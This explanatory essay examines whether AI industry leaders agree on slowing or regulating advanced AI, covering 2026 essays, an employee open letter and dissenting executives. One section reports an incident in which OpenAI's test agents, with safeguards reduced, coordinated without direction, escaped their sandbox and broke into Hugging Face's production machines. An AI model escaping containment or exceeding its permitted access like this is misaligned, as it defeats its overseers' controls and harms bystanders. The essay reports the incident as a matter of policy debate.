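# Do AI Industry Leaders Agree on Caution About Advanced AI?

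## The claim that AI leaders favour caution, and what it could mean

A common claim is that most leaders of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry want caution about advanced AI and that only a few would deal with its dangers later. These leaders know the technology well and make money from it, so their calls for restraint seem to count for more than an outsider's. But the claim is hard to check because "AI leaders" and "caution" each have several meanings. In the autumn of 2026, news agencies gave accurate but quite different accounts of the same events. A Reuters round-up carried by TimesLIVE opened with industry leaders "split" over how fast to develop AI, while an Associated Press round-up carried by Boston 25 News first presented the executives who agreed on a coordinated slowdown, then the dissenters. A year earlier, Pillay (2025), in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s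 AI Leaders*, had found that the heads of the main companies agreed AI would transform society but had "no consensus" on how to handle it.

People who urge caution about AI worry that AI systems may become more capable than the people in charge of them. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and the more capable it is, the more damage it can do. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. It could leave people less and less time to check each new system before the next one arrives. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 essay that he thinks this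 process is already starting across the industry (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

An incident in July 2026 revived an old dispute about how fast AI should advance. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, meaning that each model took long series of actions on its own, in a "sandbox" closed off from the internet, and it had disabled some safeguards to see their full ability. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents turned an internal software-management system into a message board, coordinated there without human direction and reached the internet. There they found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four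 private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the breach two days later. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face; in its technical report, OpenAI attributed the attack to the models' attempts to solve the test. The economic damage was slight, but Amodei argued that a swarm of more capable agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He gave the incident and recursive self-improvement as his reasons for wanting AI to advance more slowly.

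### Who counts as an AI leader

In its narrowest sense, "AI leaders" means the heads of *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Amodei is one. A wider sense includes executives who sell those companies chips and computing power, such as Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Journalists also use the term for senior scientists, regularly including Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

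Sometimes the "leaders" are business executives in general. Reuters added comments from the chief executives of BlackRock, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to a later version of its round-up, *Les leaders du secteur technologique, les directeurs généraux de Wall Street*. A 2023 Yale University poll, reported by Futurism, asked 119 chief executives, including leaders from Coca-Cola and Walmart, whether AI could destroy humanity. Some writers stretch the phrase to include specialists in AI safety and governance, who may not run an AI business, such as Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

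These groups differ in what they know and in what they stand to lose. Toner doesn't sell an AI model. Huang's company sells chips to the frontier developers and might sell fewer if the race slowed. Banks are financing AI infrastructure, and Reuters pointed out that a slowdown could leave them with losses on their loans. Adding or removing a group can therefore change the apparent balance of opinion even if nobody changes their mind.

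In a claim about the AI industry, it makes sense to use "AI leader" only for someone who heads or sets the direction of a company that builds advanced AI or supplies its main inputs. Amodei and Huang qualify. LeCun also qualifies, as the founder and chair of the AI company AMI Labs rather than for his scientific reputation. Toner and the bankers do not qualify.

### Four claims inside "caution"

A person who calls for caution about advanced AI may be making any of these claims:

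- The *risk claim*: advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on a global scale.
- The *act-now claim*: people should work to prevent such a catastrophe before the danger is evident.
- The *rules claim*: the law should bind developers to meet safety requirements.
- The *slow-down claim*: AI capabilities should advance more slowly than they could.

None of these follows from the one before it without some further premise, and in practice people stop at different points.

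The best-known expression of the risk claim is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 for executives and researchers to sign. The statement, quoted in InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*, calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. Calling mitigation a global priority also partly supports the act-now claim, but signing did not commit anyone to a law or a particular speed.

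People who accept the risk claim can also disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Pillay reported that in February 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, put the chance of human "annihilation" by AI at 20%. Someone who put it at one in a thousand would also accept the risk claim, but might want very different policies. A global catastrophe also doesn't have to mean extinction. Amodei's own example, for the next 6–12 months, was a swarm of agents that takes over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and does hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Denials can be narrow too. Huang told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world. Taken literally, that doesn't rule out the world ending later, or a lesser catastrophe such as Amodei's botnet attack.

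A person can accept the danger and still see little reason to act ahead of it. Eric Xu, the rotating chairperson of the Chinese technology company Huawei, comes close to this position, though he spoke of risk in general and did not say that it could be catastrophic. In the Reuters round-up that TimesLIVE carried, he conceded that American firms with "massive computing power" may see a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. He argued that Chinese firms should keep developing more powerful models while balancing innovation against risk.

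Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, accepts early safety work but does not think the law needs to require it. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires, and he thinks competition and liability give companies enough reason to do so. Liability is also law, but it makes a company pay after harm occurs, whereas the safety requirements in the rules claim would oblige it to test, report or hold back beforehand.

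Proposals for such a requirement vary widely. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, supports the rules claim but not the slow-down claim. He wants developers to have a duty to report incidents, but would leave the pace of AI to evidence and market forces. His model is civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (December 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that begins with risk assessments and audits and goes on to legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement. The two men would appear to agree in a survey limited to "regulation". Even someone who makes light of the risk claim can want rules. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, dismissed much of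 the talk of doom but also asked Congress to set AI safety standards by the end of the year.

The slow-down claim is the most contested of the four, and its critics sometimes mistake it for a demand to stop. Altman says progress will remain rapid "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A limit on speed also differs from a limit on how capable AI may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, but insisted that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

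People can also support slowing down without trusting government to oversee AI. Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay with the words "Dario is right", but he had said in the summer that an official without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was fit for release. He preferred that competitors review each other's models. Many people who believe in existential risk, however, have opposed slowing down. Pillay described a widespread belief among them that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed.

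Any statement about who holds which claim also needs a date, because a quotation from the wrong year can put a leader in the wrong camp. In 2023 Amodei signed the sentence on extinction, but he saw little merit in that year's open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which proposed pausing the training of large models for six months. He now wants a slowdown, though he still thinks the 2023 idea "made little sense back then". Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in mid-2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. By the autumn of 2026 he was welcoming "deliberate pacing", provided that it was not controlled by a handful of companies.

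### Three ways of saying "later"

The other half of the common claim, that a few leaders would deal with the dangers later, is also ambiguous. "Later" could describe at least three attitudes, and different evidence would count against each.

Some people think the danger is unreal or remote. LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in Seoul on 12 October 2026 he called an AI takeover science fiction, because present systems are not clever enough to control humanity. He said that outside mathematics and software development they mostly reproduce knowledge people have already built up, and that no superhuman system will appear overnight because AI improves gradually and in many fields at once. The exception for software is large, because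 writing software is much of what an AI system would have to do to build its successor. His argument also depends on the limits of what AI can do, so it would no longer hold if a sufficiently capable system were built.

Others grant that AI can do real harm and expect existing law and ordinary engineering to deal with it as it appears. Companies already face liability for damage and cybersecurity failures, and Huang sees no need for new regulations. His advice on existing law was to "apply that first". In early 2025, Nadella predicted that the courts would hold back powerful AI systems before they became "a real problem". LeCun pointed to a flaw that engineers know how to fix when he blamed the rogue agents of 2026 on leaky sandboxes, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

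The Hugging Face incident gives this second attitude some support. The agents were in a test with reduced protections, and Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* describes the episode as essentially a failure of safeguards. But the same facts also count against relying on companies to fix problems as they arise. OpenAI staff noticed agents using the message board in May and closed it off, but the agents kept finding ways to the internet through May and June. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Ordinary engineering might have prevented the breach if OpenAI had done it in time.

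The remaining attitude is that nobody can usefully study the danger until the systems exist. Someone can hold this view and still take the danger very seriously. Amodei states it most clearly in explaining why he saw no point in a pause in 2023. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception, he argued, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. In June 2026 he made a similar point about the law (Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*), arguing that the right policies were hard to design, even for those who wanted them, while AI's radical effects were not yet present and nobody knew what shape they would take.

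This reason for saying "later" applies only until the systems exist, and Amodei now describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". It also never ruled out all early work. Amodei had been involved in research on AI's risks since 2016, seven years before the pause that he thought premature. He accepted the act-now claim throughout and thought only slowing down should wait, which makes him hard to place in a debate that has one camp for caution and another for delay.

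## The view that AI leaders largely agree on caution

People who think AI leaders largely agree on caution point to texts that the leaders have signed or written since 2015. They think these texts deserve attention mainly because many of the leaders are rivals. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, made this argument in July 2026, after more than a thousand employees of competing companies signed one letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes him as saying that the industry has "many bitter rivalries and disagreements", so such strong consensus is "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to".

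### From Altman's blog to the extinction statement

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had no AI model to promote. He wrote that month in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that developing superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In part 2, a few days later, he asked governments to regulate its development and suggested safeguards, including a requirement that a person approve each new round of software self-improvement.

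Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who head competing companies, all signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Zuckerberg, Huang, Nadella and Musk did not, but that doesn't show that all four disagreed with it. Two months earlier, Musk had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, which was a considerably stronger demand.

The organisers of the 2023 statement also checked signatories' work email addresses and published only the names of people above a certain standing, because they thought a selective list would have more authority. The number of names therefore doesn't measure how widely people in the field agreed.

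### The employee letter of July 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic was discussing how the industry might slow down together. Its researchers warned in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. Anthropic also suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, which Scientific American reported was loosely modeled on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading companies would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed.

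*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of frontier AI companies, followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. The signatories wrote that there was "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

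The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option to slow down later.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. He also told reporters that pacing AI as models grew more capable was "in everyone's interest".

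Zvi Mowshowitz picked out the best-known signatories in his AI newsletter, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Amodei is the only head of a major frontier developer among them, and Mowshowitz described xAI as "conspicuously missing". Chief scientists help set a company's direction, so the letter is evidence of agreement among AI leaders, though mostly one level below the chief executives.

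The word "pace" matters because earlier campaigners had asked for a pause. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, a commentator on AI safety, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to refusing to attach a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

### The essays of autumn 2026

Amodei went further than the letter in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

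- Each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some coordination of this kind is legally difficult.
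- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

He committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he expected progress to continue to seem fast. He wanted the extra time for alignment research, and thought that even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

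Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post quoted by Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk agreed in three words and that Hassabis also expressed support. Leaders of four competing frontier developers had now backed a call to slow down. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view that AI leaders largely agree on caution, although Huang and Zuckerberg dissented.

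It is less clear how much they agreed to. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Altman made a definite promise about the evaluators, whom a company can let in without anyone else's agreement. Musk's reply did not commit him to any policy.

On 30 November Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that public agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models and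 could block their training or release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, which states could exceed. Amodei also wants regulation in addition to liability, which he does not believe can make AI safe on its own.

Amodei wants the government to be able to halt particular models that are too dangerous, but he opposes stopping or pausing AI development as a whole. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that they can't, he writes, it would stop. His case for slowing down rests on optimism about what careful developers can achieve, since he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also disclosed that Anthropic had put off training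 its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Altman and Brockman published their essay for OpenAI a few hours later, and they were more worried than Amodei on one point. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Their proposed limit on superintelligence could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They said the test at the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, because monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

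Thresholds need a measure of capability, and the essay favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". But according to Diario TI, Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The essay also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not.

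Altman acknowledged that the proposal was unfinished. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he called it "a high-level idea" and said it was not "a natural position for me to be excited about". He still expects rapid progress. He and Brockman want developers to keep competing, but under shared standards so that the more careful ones don't fall behind.

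Set against the four claims inside "caution", the texts support rather different things:

| Text | Risk claim | Act-now claim | Rules claim | Slow-down claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's posts, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No general slowdown |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Yes | In part | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Employee letter, July 2026 | In part: loss of control, no mention of catastrophe | Yes | Not addressed | Only as a future option |
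| Amodei, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for evaluators | Yes |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Standards, with no law specified | Only where safeguards fall behind |

The most substantive texts have the fewest authors, and Amodei alone wrote the two that clearly support all four claims. Of the six, only the extinction statement was signed by several heads of frontier developers, and it doesn't call for any particular law or pace of development. The September replies partly close this gap on the slow-down claim. Amodei and Altman still differ on who should decide. Amodei wants the law to set the limits, whereas the OpenAI essay proposes standards that developers work out together.

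### Why agreement among rivals might count

Johnston argues that people inside these companies know the systems best and warn of the same danger even though they compete with one another. He concludes that outsiders should take the warning seriously.

Employees of AI companies have a strong claim to special knowledge of what is happening now, because they see models before the public does and watch how the work changes. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the employee letter that AI models do more of that work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, but that he did not know "if or where it tops out". Even according to the letter, nobody can easily predict how much automated research will speed things up. Insiders can therefore describe the trend well, but their knowledge is a weaker guide to where it leads,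 which also depends on how governments, attackers and the public respond.

Competition should make agreement more informative, because a company that thought the danger imaginary could try to win customers by saying so. It also makes it awkward for a company to give a warning that applies to its own products. But most of these leaders are asking for a slowdown that would bind their rivals too, which would set each of them back much less than slowing down alone. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Rivals could support such a plan for different reasons, and some critics think self-interest is one of them.

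The rivals also did not form their views fully independently. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei worked there before founding Anthropic. They took part in the same early discussions of AI risk. If those discussions rested on a mistake, several of them may share it, so agreement among the four leaders does not amount to four separate pieces of evidence.

The leaders broadly share a fear that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, but they are less united about the cause. Amodei worries that capabilities will outrun alignment research, and he thinks enough time and care could solve the problem. Altman and Brockman think solving alignment might not be enough, because people could lose control of a system simply by failing to understand it. A government that accepted Amodei's diagnosis would mainly give researchers more time, while one that accepted Altman and Brockman's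 would also need a limit that stayed in place after the research had succeeded.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for the work behind today's AI, both signed the extinction statement. Hinton had left Google that same month to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio is a university professor in Montreal. Unlike AI company executives, neither needs to sell an AI model, so their support makes it hard to explain the risk claim as a sales pitch. It does not settle whether the claim is true, and LeCun, who has much the same expertise, rejects it.

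Hinton and Bengio also want stricter limits than the executives do. In October 2025 both signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Under both Amodei's plan and OpenAI's, companies would keep building more capable AI. The two scientists can therefore agree with the executives about how serious the danger is while disagreeing about how to respond.

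### What a signature shows

The employee letter is the nearest thing to a count of opinion inside the companies. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation that Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, made on the first evening using LinkedIn's employee count for each company. Trask found 546 signatories among 5,567 employees at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 among 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 among 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9%). Together, the signatories made up about 4% of the three companies' employees.

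These percentages are rough because they rely on what people write in their LinkedIn profiles, not on figures from the companies. The Google percentage has a further problem, because the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at its cloud business, while the headcount appears to cover only DeepMind. More people also signed after Trask made his count.

Even exact percentages would reveal little about the views of employees who did not sign. Some may have disagreed, but others may not have seen the letter in time, or may have agreed with it and preferred to stay out of a public campaign. Because a letter collects only the names of supporters, the same list could come from a company where nearly everyone supports the request or from one where most people oppose it.

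Support was uneven between companies, too. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the list from the first day, lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic supplied 47% of the names, although on the LinkedIn figures it employs only about a fifth of the staff at the three companies in Trask's calculation. About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. For a claim about leaders, though, the signatories' rank matters more than their number, and Mowshowitz observes that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed.

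Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks its drafters made it easy to sign. They separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers. People with quite different beliefs could therefore sign it.

Seventy signatories left public comments, which support his claim. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted the companies to coordinate to slow it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the present pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that trying to pace development could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one in a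 crisis. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the security capabilities of frontier models but worried about attacks on hospitals and schools.

They also differed about government. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave what he called "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he is deeply wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted the industry to redirect more of its effort to safety, and did not take slowing down to mean less research and development.

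The seventy comments cannot show how common each opinion was, because people who comment on a letter may differ from those who only sign it. They do show that a signature is weak evidence of any view beyond support for the request itself. That request is still a substantial point of agreement. All the signatories accepted the act-now claim that governments should start developing the means of slowing AI before anyone is sure they will be needed. They did not have to agree on whether or when to use those means.

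Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, saw a drawback in the letter's vague phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take it to mean models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, while many signatories had in mind machines that displace humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the drafters had made the phrase ambiguous on purpose and were right to do so, since a blunter text would have lost signatures.

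Some signatories hoped to change the situation by making their opinion public. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A company afraid to slow down alone needs to know that others would join it, and public signatures can help with that even if most employees stay silent. But this requires everyone to draw the same conclusion from the signatures. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies saw that the others "also think we need to slow this down", but Hadfield signed the same letter without holding that view.

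## The view that risks should be dealt with as they appear

Huang, Zuckerberg and LeCun all oppose a coordinated slowdown, but for different reasons. Huang trusts existing law and ordinary engineering to handle what goes wrong. Zuckerberg trusts each developer to set a safe pace for itself, because he expects customers and courts to punish one that doesn't. LeCun does not believe that today's kind of AI can become dangerous enough to justify the alarm. "Deal with the dangers later" describes LeCun's position fairly accurately, but it is less accurate for Huang and Zuckerberg, who accept a good deal of precaution.

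### Huang: existing law, and stopping when a product is unsafe

In July 2026 Huang asked policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not happened. According to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he warned that overreaction could slow AI adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. He called scaring workers and companies away from AI the greater danger.

Huang set out his legal position in September. "We don't need any new laws," he said at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, after Amodei had spoken on the same stage (Stanciuc (2026), in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). At a meeting on AI that King Charles hosted in Scotland, Huang said that lawmakers should regulate products (Stanciuc (2026), in *Regulate the products*). He named the laws he had in mind as product liability, which makes a company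 pay for the harm its defective products cause, and the law on unauthorized entry (CBS News, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

Huang wants new regulation only once a gap in existing law is clear, Whiteside reports in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*. The Hugging Face breach may already have revealed such a gap. Laws against breaking into computers usually depend on intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. Liability law gives a company a reason to test its models before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or let an outsider check the results.

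Huang is stricter about engineering safety than his critics often allow. He called safety "job one" at Dreamforce and said that choosing between speed and safety was "a false choice". He advised companies to "run as fast as you can", but to pause if the company seemed out of control or the product was not going to be safe, according to TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* (2026). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) reports a harsher view, in which his reasoning implies that a company with no way to contain its experiments should close rather than slow down.

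*Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts Huang's August advice that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control with his later answer that the chance of the world ending by 2030 is "0%". The two statements are compatible, because the first is conditional advice and the second is a forecast. Huang had also repeated the advice at Dreamforce days before he gave the forecast. He does not dismiss every fear about AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Doomsday By 2030?* (2026) reports that he disagreed with President Trump, who had called such fears a "hoax".

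Huang therefore belongs with the people who expect law and engineering to deal with harm as it appears, but "later" is an unfair description of someone who would stop an unsafe product before its release. In December he went a little further. His prepared remarks for a congressional interview supported both open and closed AI models if they undergo "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", a phrase quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*. (Anyone can download and run an open model, whereas the developer of a closed one keeps it on its own machines.)

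The weak point of Huang's rule is that it leaves the decision to the company, which stops when it feels that it has lost control. Someone inside has to notice in time and be willing to say so. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack about a week after it began. Huang also compares AI with the airline industry, where a focus on safety is necessary but need not alarm anyone. But aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and Gong Ke used the same industry to argue for binding rules.

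### Zuckerberg: each developer answers for its own pace

Zuckerberg thinks companies have to make AI agents trustworthy to sell them. In a post on 15 September, he predicted that trust and alignment would soon be the capabilities that most distinguish models. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, as quoted in Business Today's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don't need to slow down*. He argued that users would not want an agent that ignored their instructions, and that a company whose model caused harm would face liability.

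Zuckerberg's main evidence is Meta's own conduct. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Meta delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking competitors to do the same. Zuckerberg also supports independent evaluators and wants companies to put most of their computing power into products that serve people, rather than into a race towards recursive self-improvement. Delaying a model before it has hurt anybody is acting early, so he accepts that his own company should act before harm appears, but he rejects the idea that all companies must slow down together.

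He explained his thinking more fully on 10 August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. In this essay, he worries most that one company, government or AI system could have far more power than everyone else. He expects safety to come from a balance of power in which billions of people have capable agents that check one another. On this view, restricting advanced AI to a few careful companies could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

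The essay also takes a wait-and-see approach to some risks. On biological weapons, Zuckerberg says that there are few precedents to show how likely the danger is, and that Meta and others should adjust their strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples". In the meantime, he would control dangerous physical materials and speed up the development of cures. On recursive self-improvement, he similarly says that developers should watch the systems closely and coordinate if they see any sign of harmful behaviour. This fits his 2024 comments, reported by the Future of Life Institute, that AI deception was a longer-term theoretical risk and that Meta focused more on "the types of risks that we see today".

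However, markets reward the kind of alignment that customers can see, and Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals. An agent could do that perfectly while harming someone else. Hugging Face was a bystander in OpenAI's test, not the customer. Liability is supposed to protect bystanders, but the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters because no company can pay out more than it is worth.

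Zuckerberg's account of recursive self-improvement also counts against waiting. He writes that a self-improving system might learn to get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. It could then outweigh all its rivals combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear", and nobody could count on correcting that mistake afterwards. His solution is for companies committed to serving individuals to build enough computing power in advance. This is also early preparation, though very different from Amodei's.

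Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues from game theory that a coordinated effort fails if one party does not comply, and doubts whether pacing was ever realistic. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down while Meta did not, they would lose ground to it. Zuckerberg can reasonably answer that Meta slowed down without any pact, but Meta chose when to start and stop, and competitors cannot plan around a slowdown on those terms.

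### LeCun and Ng: the dangerous systems do not exist yet

The best-known argument for leaving the danger until later is one Andrew Ng made in 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People had not even landed there, so nobody could say what the problem would look like or do anything useful about it. Ng thought both that the danger was remote and that work on it would be premature.

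The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered him in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell pointed out that people were already spending huge resources on making AI more capable. He said a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

LeCun's version is more technical. In 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, he said that superintelligence was not worth worrying about until researchers had at least "a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. He still thinks current designs are wrong. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he called large language models (LLMs) very limited and said they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn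 mainly by predicting the next word in a text.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which builds an internal representation of its surroundings and uses it to predict what will happen. He believes that a system needs such a "world model" to understand the physical world. In Seoul on 12 October, he added that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. With suitable safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jets (박).

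The label "later" fits LeCun better than Huang or Zuckerberg, since he does think catastrophic danger is remote. But he does not excuse carelessness with existing systems, and he assumes safety standards when he compares AI with jets. If he is right about LLMs, much of today's alignment research concerns systems that will never become very dangerous. However, he is also trying to build what he considers a better kind of system, a world model. If he succeeded, his reassurance about LLMs would not apply to it, and the people responsible for making it safe would have little experience with it.

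### The case for waiting and the reply to it

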